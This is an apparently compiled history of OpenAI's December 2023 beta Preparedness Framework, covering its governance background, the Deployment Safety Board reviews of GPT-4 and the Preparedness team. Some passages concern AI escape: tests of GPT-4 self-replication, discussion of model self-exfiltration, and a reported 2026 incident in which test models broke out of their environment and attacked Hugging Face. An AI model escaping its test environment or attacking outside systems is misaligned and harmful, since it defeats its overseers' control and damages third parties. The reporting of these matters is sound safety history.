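# Origins of OpenAI's December 2023 beta Preparedness Framework

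## OpenAI, its board and its safety promises in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a 27-page policy from the developer of ChatGPT. It set out how the company would rate its most advanced AI models for catastrophic risk, which ratings would stop it from releasing a model or developing it further, and who inside the company would decide. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The company called the text a living document and later revised it as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025.

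The beta framework came at the end of a crowded half-year.

- 21 July 2023: The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI and six other companies.
- 26 July: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.
- September: Anthropic, a rival developer, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. A few days later, on 26 September, the testing group ARC Evals published a general account of such policies.
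- 26 October: OpenAI announced a new Preparedness team and reported on its July commitments ahead of a summit in Britain.
- Early November: The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit.
- 17 November: OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.
- 29 November: Altman formally returned to the post, as Fortune (2023) reported that day.
- 18 December: OpenAI published the beta framework.

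### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones, so which models qualify changes with each release. Some 2023 definitions were stricter. When OpenAI announced its new team in October, it used the term only for models that would exceed the most advanced ones then in existence. The White House commitments had a similar scope. According to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. Read literally, this excluded every model OpenAI was selling when it signed. The text's examples of the existing frontier included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

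A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Safety evaluations usually test what harmful work it could do, either for a person who asks or on its own. OpenAI (2023) described several such tests of GPT-4 in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, its October report for the British summit. In one, testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions about weapons. Research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but that the model did shorten the search for scattered public information and put it in terms a non-expert could follow. In another test, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with early access to GPT-4, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without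 human help, and found that early versions did this badly.

Red teaming is less structured than an evaluation, which often produces a score that a developer can compare across models. Red teamers look for whatever goes wrong. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) defines red teaming as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. In practice the two methods overlap. OpenAI's comparison with search engines, for example, was part of its red teaming. The cybersecurity experts OpenAI hired to probe GPT-4 found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough to fit in the model's input, but was poor at turning them into working attacks. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and by expanding its monitoring.

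By early 2023 OpenAI was looking for most of the dangers it would later rate in its Preparedness Framework. It was harder to decide what the company should have to do after a bad result, and who could make it do so.

### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Within a few years they had decided that the work would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, more than they expected to raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and all investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI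 Charter, a published statement of principles, came before their own financial interest.

By 2023 this subsidiary was a large business selling access to ChatGPT and its underlying models. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and the directors could act without consulting it, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). The venture capital firms with shares had no seats either. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) drew on a late-2022 chart of the corporate structure, in which the nonprofit held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors.

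Six people sat on the board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Accounts differ slightly on whether OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake. OpenAI's 2019 rule allowed only a minority of directors to hold one at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. Mathews reported a stricter rule, under which no director could hold a financial interest. In its statement of 17 November 2023, the board said only that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity (OpenAI,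 2023). In each account, most of the people with the final vote on a safety question would not profit from the outcome.

The directors had broad powers over the chief executive. The nonprofit's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, are public because OpenAI had to file them with California's registry of charities as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the bylaws, the chief executive ran the business "subject to control of the Board". The board elected the officers every year and could remove any of them with or without cause, subject only to any rights under an employment contract. Any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. A majority of the directors made a quorum, and a majority of those present could make decisions.

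With six directors attending, four votes could dismiss the chief executive, as BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports. If only four had attended, three votes would have been enough.

Nobody outside the room could vote the directors out. In an ordinary company shareholders can replace a board whose decisions they dislike. The OpenAI nonprofit had no shareholders, and its only members in the legal sense were the directors themselves, who alone could elect or remove a director or amend the bylaws. (They may have amended them between 2016 and 2023, though the events of November 2023 fit the original text.)

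OpenAI's backers also had informal influence over it. Mathews quoted a colleague who said that OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and that by relying on one corporation for most of its money and computing it had in effect handed over control that no contract recorded. Karen Brenner, a specialist in business law at New York University, made the point more mildly, telling Confino that investors had little formal say in OpenAI but a good deal of influence, because they provided the capital. A director had the right to try to halt a product on safety grounds, but would have had to take Microsoft's reaction into account.

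The beta framework took over this arrangement instead of changing it. OpenAI wrote there that its leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, would decide by default, and that the board could reverse a decision as the company's "ultimate governing body". The directors had held that authority since 2016. What they had lacked was a written routine for using it on questions of catastrophic risk. (The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still has control, but since October 2025 the business beneath it has been a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, of which Microsoft then held roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

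### The July commitments

OpenAI presented the beta framework as another way of meeting commitments it had made to the White House in July. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had made the same eight commitments, which were grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covering much the same issues came into force.

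| Heading | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Red-team models, internally and externally, before major releases; share information on risks with one another and with governments |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights against theft and insiders; reward outsiders who report weaknesses |
| Trust | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images; publish reports on what models can and cannot do; research societal risks such as bias; build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer |

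Two of these bear directly on the later framework. One is the protection of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions, so the companies agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs required it and to watch for insider threats. Preventing exfiltration, meaning the theft or escape of weights, became one purpose of the beta framework's security rule.

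The other is red teaming, in which companies were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. OpenAI later chose four kinds of risk to rate in the beta framework: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. All but persuasion have a clear counterpart in the July list.

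OpenAI seems to have been using its risk categories before the White House commitments of July 2023. By its account, outside testers had examined GPT-4 for cyber risk, self-replication, risks from tool use and help with CBRN weapons before the model's release that March. The July text therefore looks like a record of what at least one leading developer was already testing, which the government then asked others to match. But OpenAI wrote that account in October to explain how it was keeping its July promises, so it had reason to stress the overlap.

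The same October report gives some idea of how much the commitments had changed OpenAI's practices after three months. OpenAI had published a system card, a public account of a model's behaviour and safety testing, for its image generator DALL-E 3, and had tested whether the model could help with CBRN weapons. It had done both for GPT-4 without any commitment to do so. OpenAI was still internally evaluating a tool to recognise DALL-E 3 images. With other members of the Frontier Model Forum, it had started a working group on how laboratories could confidentially tell one another about dangerous capabilities they discovered.

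Under the July text, a company could keep its promise to red-team a model, find something alarming, and still release it. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. The text also did not require companies to brief senior managers before that decision, or to let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one that might still change. Ee and O'Brien also questioned how much force voluntary promises would have without legislation.

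### The British summit and responsible scaling policies

Before its AI Safety Summit in early November, the British government asked the leading developers for their policies on what it called responsible capability scaling, meaning how they would manage risk as their models grew more capable. Amazon, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft all published documents in reply, according to *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the new policies. OpenAI replied with its October report, three weeks before the board dismissed Altman. The report went through the July commitments one by one and mentioned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that approved releases of the most capable models. OpenAI also announced in the report that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, with a governance structure for accountability and oversight.

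Governments were asking for these documents when they had little law of their own to apply. The Federation thought the companies were stepping in because comprehensive regulation had not caught up with the technology, and on balance it approved. But it also saw a risk that companies that look careful could weaken the case for regulating them, and that policymakers could come to rely on promises they cannot enforce.

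The responsible scaling policy was the model for most of this. ARC Evals (now METR) had tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, and it helped Anthropic write the first such policy in September 2023. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer sets capability thresholds in advance, states what security and limits on use each one requires, and tests its models during development to see whether they are approaching the next threshold. If the protections are not ready in time, the developer holds back. Anthropic called its steps AI Safety Levels and committed itself to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. One threshold was a model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which the Federation thought too vague to bind an unwilling company. The advantage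 over the July commitments is that a developer has to decide what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product and a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged responsible scaling policies in the introduction to the beta framework, and the Federation found the framework similar in structure to what ARC Evals had outlined, under a different name.

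## The GPT-4 reviews by OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a review procedure for its most capable models before any developer published a responsible scaling policy. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body with Microsoft, had to approve any decision by either company to release a model above an agreed level of capability. Microsoft (2023), in its report for the British summit, wrote that the two companies established the DSB's procedures in 2021, well before any regulation or outside commitment required them. The DSB was the closest thing the Preparedness Framework had to a predecessor inside OpenAI, whose October report listed it among the existing safety efforts that the framework would "complement and extend".

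### What the DSB approved

Under the review process Microsoft described, the two companies first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff wrote detailed papers for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Where appropriate, the papers covered outside evaluations and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The review also examined the model's capabilities. Microsoft alone then ran a second review of the finished product, where it could add protections and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the chatbot it built on GPT-4 and other models, these included content filters and a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation.

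In these reports, neither company gave the thresholds, named the DSB's members or explained what result would have led the DSB to refuse a release. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment that had qualified for review, while Microsoft wrote that the DSB had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both can be right if the other models came after GPT-4. In that case, the procedures dated from 2021 but had not been used before the GPT-4 review.

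The DSB dealt only with deployment and had no role in earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size or capability. OpenAI did not explain this limit, but one possible reason is that release was the decision the companies shared. OpenAI trained the models on Microsoft's computers, and both companies sold products built on them. The DSB therefore did not cover dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. The beta framework later covered that period with rules on security and further development.

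OpenAI wrote that the DSB had some of the features people associated with responsible scaling policies: it concentrated on the most capable systems, relied heavily on adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. At least in the published descriptions, it lacked the protections fixed in advance for each threshold that give such policies their force, and crossing a DSB threshold only started a review.

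On one point the DSB was closer to the later framework than to the policies of rivals. OpenAI explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become far more capable without growing much in scale, for example through better algorithms. The DSB's thresholds already depended on capability. (OpenAI later gave a committee of its own board a comparable power. According to OpenAI (2025), in a report on its voluntary commitments, the Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns.)

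### What testers found in GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the DSB's review of GPT-4 and would use them in designing the Preparedness Framework, but it did not list them. The framework most clearly follows the GPT-4 reviews in its choice of risks. OpenAI's October report covered four kinds of test on GPT-4, and most correspond closely to a category in the beta framework.

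| Risk | What testers did | What they found | Nearest tracked category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | Put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines | GPT-4 saved time but was not enough by itself to produce a weapon | CBRN |
| Cyber exploitation | Tried GPT-4 on discovering, assessing and exploiting software vulnerabilities | It could explain some vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks | Cybersecurity |
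| Social engineering | Compared GPT-4 with existing tools for choosing targets and writing deceptive messages | It was unreliable on facts but wrote realistic messages when it had background on the target | Cybersecurity, with some overlap with persuasion |
| Autonomous replication | Checked whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources | They were ineffective | Model autonomy |

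For CBRN and social engineering, the testers compared GPT-4 with existing tools. This is a sensible baseline because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would find. OpenAI kept the comparison with existing resources when it defined the CBRN risk levels in the beta framework. It also repeated the CBRN exercise on its image generator, DALL-E 3, to test whether the model's diagrams and visual instructions could help someone obtain or spread such weapons. Red teamers found minimal risk because the model was inaccurate on these subjects, it refused some requests, and its images could not supply the materials and access an attack would require.

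Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access. Expert red teamers found that GPT-4 was not a ready-made improvement on existing methods, because it struggled to list suitable targets or to work recent information into a message. But someone who already knew a lot about the target could use it to write convincing text. OpenAI reported this result under cyber capabilities, and it is the closest thing in the October report to a test of persuasion. Persuasion therefore had the weakest precedent of the four categories, although OpenAI had already named it in October as a risk it planned to track.

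The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treated self-replication as one form of power-seeking, in which a model tries to gain resources and influence. It concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate autonomously. The evidence was thin, since ARC's experiments were preliminary and used early versions of the model. The result was more reassuring about those versions than about what a later one might do with better tools or more training.

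Risks from tool use, which outside testers had also examined, did not become a category of their own.

OpenAI did not specify a test result that would have stopped the release of GPT-4. It described its findings in words such as "ineffective" or "insufficient", without a rating scale. The model was trained further after the cyber tests, but the October report has no second measurement to show how much that training reduced the risk. The beta framework's scorecard addressed both problems, with fixed risk levels and separate ratings before and after mitigations.

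### The release in India

In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell had joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) She was a witness in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

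Campbell did not think this model was very dangerous, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have safety procedures that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. She also complained more broadly that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation, where people commonly discussed safety, into one focused on products. OpenAI disbanded her team in 2024 and she left. Piedmont Exedra, reporting from the courtroom, quoted her as saying the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

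Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that building AGI probably required a great deal of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Neither concession contradicts her account of the Indian release.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had described the same episode a year earlier in a book about Altman. According to Business Today's summary of Hagey's account, *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), the Indian test was the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment, and the independent directors learned of it informally. Altman also told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved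 only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. If that is correct, the directors had no reliable way to learn what their own company's safety body had decided. This was one of several complaints they had about being uninformed.

Microsoft had commented on its Indian tests long before the trial. In February 2023, after a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with the new Bing chatbot, Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had apparently reached users in India months earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This statement and Campbell's account can both be true despite the apparent tension, because a test that began with older models in 2020 could have switched to GPT-4 by late 2022. The statement did not address DSB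 approval, which was not yet a public issue.

Bing had already strained relations between the companies. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lokmat Times relayed in June 2023. OpenAI may have had little practical ability to prevent a release. In its October report, OpenAI said it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. A partner with the weights and its own data centres can run a model without further help, so the DSB depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

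In the beta framework, OpenAI (2023) assigned risk review to an internal Safety Advisory Group. This made the procedure easier to enforce within OpenAI, but the group could not bind Microsoft on its own.

### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

The other episode took place inside OpenAI. On 6 May 2026, the court in Oakland saw a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

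Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and testified that his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The discrepancy matched a broader criticism in her testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

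The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI #12* that Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Accounts conflict on whether the DSB reviewed it. TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, reports that Murati made sure it did. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. Murati was best placed to know, so her account deserves more weight than a lawyer's argument, but TokenFeed's brief summary is weak evidence of exactly what she said.

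There is better evidence for the conversation with Altman, but much of it comes from Murati. Sutskever included the incident in a memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. He testified that Murati had supplied the screenshots for that part of the memo and that he had never asked Kwon about the incident. He also conceded to OpenAI's lawyer that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. His memo is therefore a poor independent check on Murati's testimony. The screenshots are stronger evidence because they show messages from the time.

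Altman's reported answers at the trial were general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so", and he acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the DSB.

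Altman's critics disagreed about how much the review itself mattered. thezvi, who thought the directors had good reason to dismiss him, wrote that not sending GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB "was not crazy" and that the serious offence was misreporting the lawyer's opinion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that, assuming Molo's facts were correct, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

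Part of the difficulty was the DSB's rules, at least as Microsoft published them. They required a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", which left unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo counted as a new model or an update to one the DSB had already approved. Microsoft did not say who would decide such a case. At OpenAI, Murati had to ask the general counsel whether the chief executive had described the lawyer's advice correctly.

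## The Preparedness team announced in October 2023

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October 2023, in a blog post written partly for the British summit. The team would measure and forecast catastrophic risks from the company's frontier models, and write and maintain the policy for managing those risks. Unlike the reviews of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the policy was to cover all of development.

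According to OpenAI, managing these risks meant answering questions like these:

- How dangerous are frontier systems when people misuse them, now and in the future?
- How can the company build a sound framework for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against dangerous capabilities?
- If someone stole the weights of a frontier model, what might they do with them?

Two of these questions concern human wrongdoers, and none mentions a model acting on its own. But OpenAI also gave the team four risks to track: individualized persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running as conditions change.

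OpenAI promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that would explain how it tested for dangerous capabilities, what protective action it could take and who would be accountable. The post also advertised jobs on the team and launched a public challenge to identify overlooked kinds of misuse, partly to find recruits.

### Aleksander Madry and the first members

The head of the team, Aleksander Madry, was an AI professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, co-led its AI Policy Forum and had joined OpenAI in 2023, according to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*. He said he had moved because a company building AI was a good place from which to shape its effect on society. (He resigned when the board dismissed Altman in November and came back when Altman did.)

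Madry described his approach in a talk dated 9 December 2023, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023). He wanted to measure risks that the field mostly described through scenarios, and he thought the claim that a risk is not yet real needed especially good evidence. He also wanted protections in place before a dangerous capability appeared, since a company that discovers one late may already have caused harm or had the model stolen. The beta framework includes both ideas, the first in its evaluations and the second in its rule that security must be ready by the time a model reaches high risk.

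According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, the team had four people, including Madry, when OpenAI published the framework, and he expected to expand it to between 15 and 20, about the size of the company's other two safety teams. An OpenAI employee posting as leopold named Tejal and Kevin as early members in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* (leopold). Madry pointed out Todor and Kevin in his talk. If both mentions of Kevin refer to the same person, these three and Madry make up the four. Tejal is probably Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who later managed much of the team's work.

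Four people had to design tests for four kinds of risk, forecast how each would develop, look for new ones and send monthly reports to the leadership. OpenAI expected them to call on other teams for help, but the company lacked some of the expertise they needed. A computer scientist testing a model's help with weapons may not recognise which advice matters. IBJ reported that Madry was hiring national security specialists from outside AI. He also wanted recruits who would ask themselves, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" IBJ also reported that he was starting discussions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees nuclear technology in the United States.

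Some outsiders doubted that the team would have any power. One commenter on leopold's post asked whether senior managers would listen if Preparedness concluded that OpenAI should stop research on AGI. If not, the commenter wrote, the team could turn out to be "safety-washing", a way to make the company look careful. Another thought the question moot because rivals would carry on without OpenAI. The first replied that if OpenAI publicly stopped, its rivals would face heavy pressure to stop too. A third complained that leopold had not answered.

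A reader commenting on the copy of *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* on the forum LessWrong raised a narrower concern. The reader wrote that a responsible scaling policy might require a laboratory to stop scaling for months or years, and was surprised that OpenAI had left such commitments to a team with such a specific focus. The beta framework partly answered both concerns. It contained rules for halting development, but the Preparedness team could only give leadership evidence and recommendations.

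### Who handled which danger

According to a report by The Information, summarised in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI had abandoned its search for a new head of trust and safety after Dave Willner left in July 2023, and was replacing that division with three safety teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. "Replacing" is imprecise, at least for Superalignment, which was led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and was trying to find out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. It gave no comparable figure for Preparedness in its October report for the summit.

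In his December talk, Madry placed the teams along a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, tried to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's systems. Superalignment, at the other, was concerned with bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the remaining risk of bad people using AI to do harm.

The descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness overlap, since both cover someone using ChatGPT to help with a cyberattack. Madry seems to have separated the teams mainly by time. His Preparedness team would track bad actors' changing abilities and work out how to contain them, while Safety Systems dealt with products already in use. Axios described the division entirely in terms of time, with Safety Systems working on current tools, Superalignment on future systems that exceed human ability, and Preparedness on the most powerful models as OpenAI developed and introduced them.

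A model that copies itself to an outside computer without being told to is hard to place in this scheme. Nobody is misusing it, so on Madry's spectrum it belongs to Superalignment. But OpenAI had included autonomous replication on Preparedness's list, and according to Axios, Preparedness would also be responsible if the model was still in development.

In the beta framework, OpenAI gave two reasons for the model autonomy category. The first was misuse, because people could use an autonomous model to run large operations that adapt and evade attempts to shut them down. The second was that a model needs autonomy to exfiltrate itself. A model able to do so under the security then in place would rate as critical, whether or not it had any tendency to try. The Preparedness team would measure that ability, and the Security team would be responsible for the defences.

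OpenAI used a separate condition to address the alignment question of whether a model would attempt critical-level tasks on its own. To protect against critical pre-mitigation risk, the company needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start such tasks unless explicitly instructed to. The framework did not assign a particular team to produce this evidence. Superalignment was the obvious candidate, although it mainly studied systems more capable than people.

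Leike, who co-led Superalignment, also treated escape as an ability developers should measure, as the title of his post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, republished by PicoBlog, suggests. In a passage quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, he argued that better security makes escape harder, but that any model that still gets out will be more capable and so able to do more harm. He thought an escaped model would most likely fall behind newer ones, because keeping up would require many processors and world-class skill in machine learning. On this view, the danger depends on what else the model can do, which Preparedness was supposed to find out.

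In a related case in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as described in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). An attack from inside a test differs from a model copying its own weights, but it is just as hard to assign to one team. The models had the hacking skills that Preparedness was tracking and used them without a malicious user.

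Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blamed a badly built test environment. The blog's own view was that a misaligned AI had gone rogue, even though in some sense it was only doing the task OpenAI had set. Both explanations can be true, but they implicate different teams. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's response included a two-week pause in training and new security protocols.

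### Why OpenAI called it a Preparedness Framework

On 26 October OpenAI called the policy it was writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" in the blog post and a "Preparedness Framework" in the report for the summit. Both texts described its contents in almost the same words, so the names clearly referred to the same document. leopold described it to colleagues outside the company as OpenAI's version of a responsible scaling policy.

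OpenAI avoided that existing term, its summit report explained, because capability can jump without more scale, and it wanted its policy to apply however a model became more capable. In line with this reasoning, the beta framework committed OpenAI to repeating its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as from more processing power. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model. New estimates using the technique show that the next model, though no larger than planned, will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, and the team asks for an urgent review.

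The explanation is weak as a criticism of other companies' policies, though, because Anthropic's safety levels also depended on what a model could do, and its policy would have applied to a capable small model too. Unlike "preparedness", the name "responsible scaling" does imply that a developer will limit how it scales. OpenAI did not give this difference as a reason, and its framework did include conditions for stopping. By 6 December, when Madry submitted his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) to a United States Senate forum on AI, he was using "Preparedness Framework", which became the title.

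### How the list of risks changed by December

OpenAI's list always had four entries, and cybersecurity was on every version. The wording of the other three changed.

| Text | Persuasion | Weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, 26 October | Individualized persuasion | CBRN | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Summit report, 26 October, passage on the framework | Persuasion | Chemical and biological | Autonomy |
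| Summit report, 26 October, passage on the team | Persuasion | CBRN | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Madry's Senate statement, 6 December | Individualized persuasion | CBRN | Model autonomy |
| Beta framework, 18 December | Persuasion | CBRN | Model autonomy |

The most substantive change was to model autonomy. The beta framework kept replication and adaptation under this category and added AI research and development, a danger none of the October lists had mentioned. A model that could do AI research without human help could therefore receive a critical rating even if it never copied itself.

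OpenAI broadened the persuasion category too, dropping the word "individualized" and placing its tests for deception and social engineering there instead of under cybersecurity. It also added a standing search for "unknown unknowns", which Madry had already described in his Senate statement as a separate line of work.

OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. This may be why the list stayed so short while the entries grew. In the 2025 version, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved autonomous replication, along with nuclear and radiological threats, to a list of research categories that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It removed persuasion from the framework.

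### The team after 2023

Madry led Preparedness for less than a year. In July 2024 Altman announced that Madry was moving to a "very important research project" and that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over "as part of unifying our safety work", according to *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (Kaur and Biswas, 2024). OpenAI said Madry would have a bigger role in its research organisation.

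By then the division of safety work he had described in December was already breaking up. OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In a February 2025 account of this work, OpenAI still assigned Preparedness to identify, forecast and quantify catastrophic risks. "Safety and alignment research teams" now researched systems that reliably follow human intent, and separate platform safety teams watched for misuse and enforced the rules.

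Weng left the company in November 2024. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that Quiñonero Candela had also stepped down, and OpenAI published the 2025 version of the framework shortly after Obsolete asked it for comment. That December, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that he had gone on to lead recruiting, which left Preparedness without a dedicated permanent head. OpenAI was by then advertising the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The job was in Safety Systems, a team that Madry had distinguished from his own two years earlier.

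OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company reorganised its safety work again that July, merging it with research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left.

On 17 August 2026 Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The company had given responsibility for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model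 development". One of the newspaper's sources described growing anxiety that the company was not concentrating enough.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

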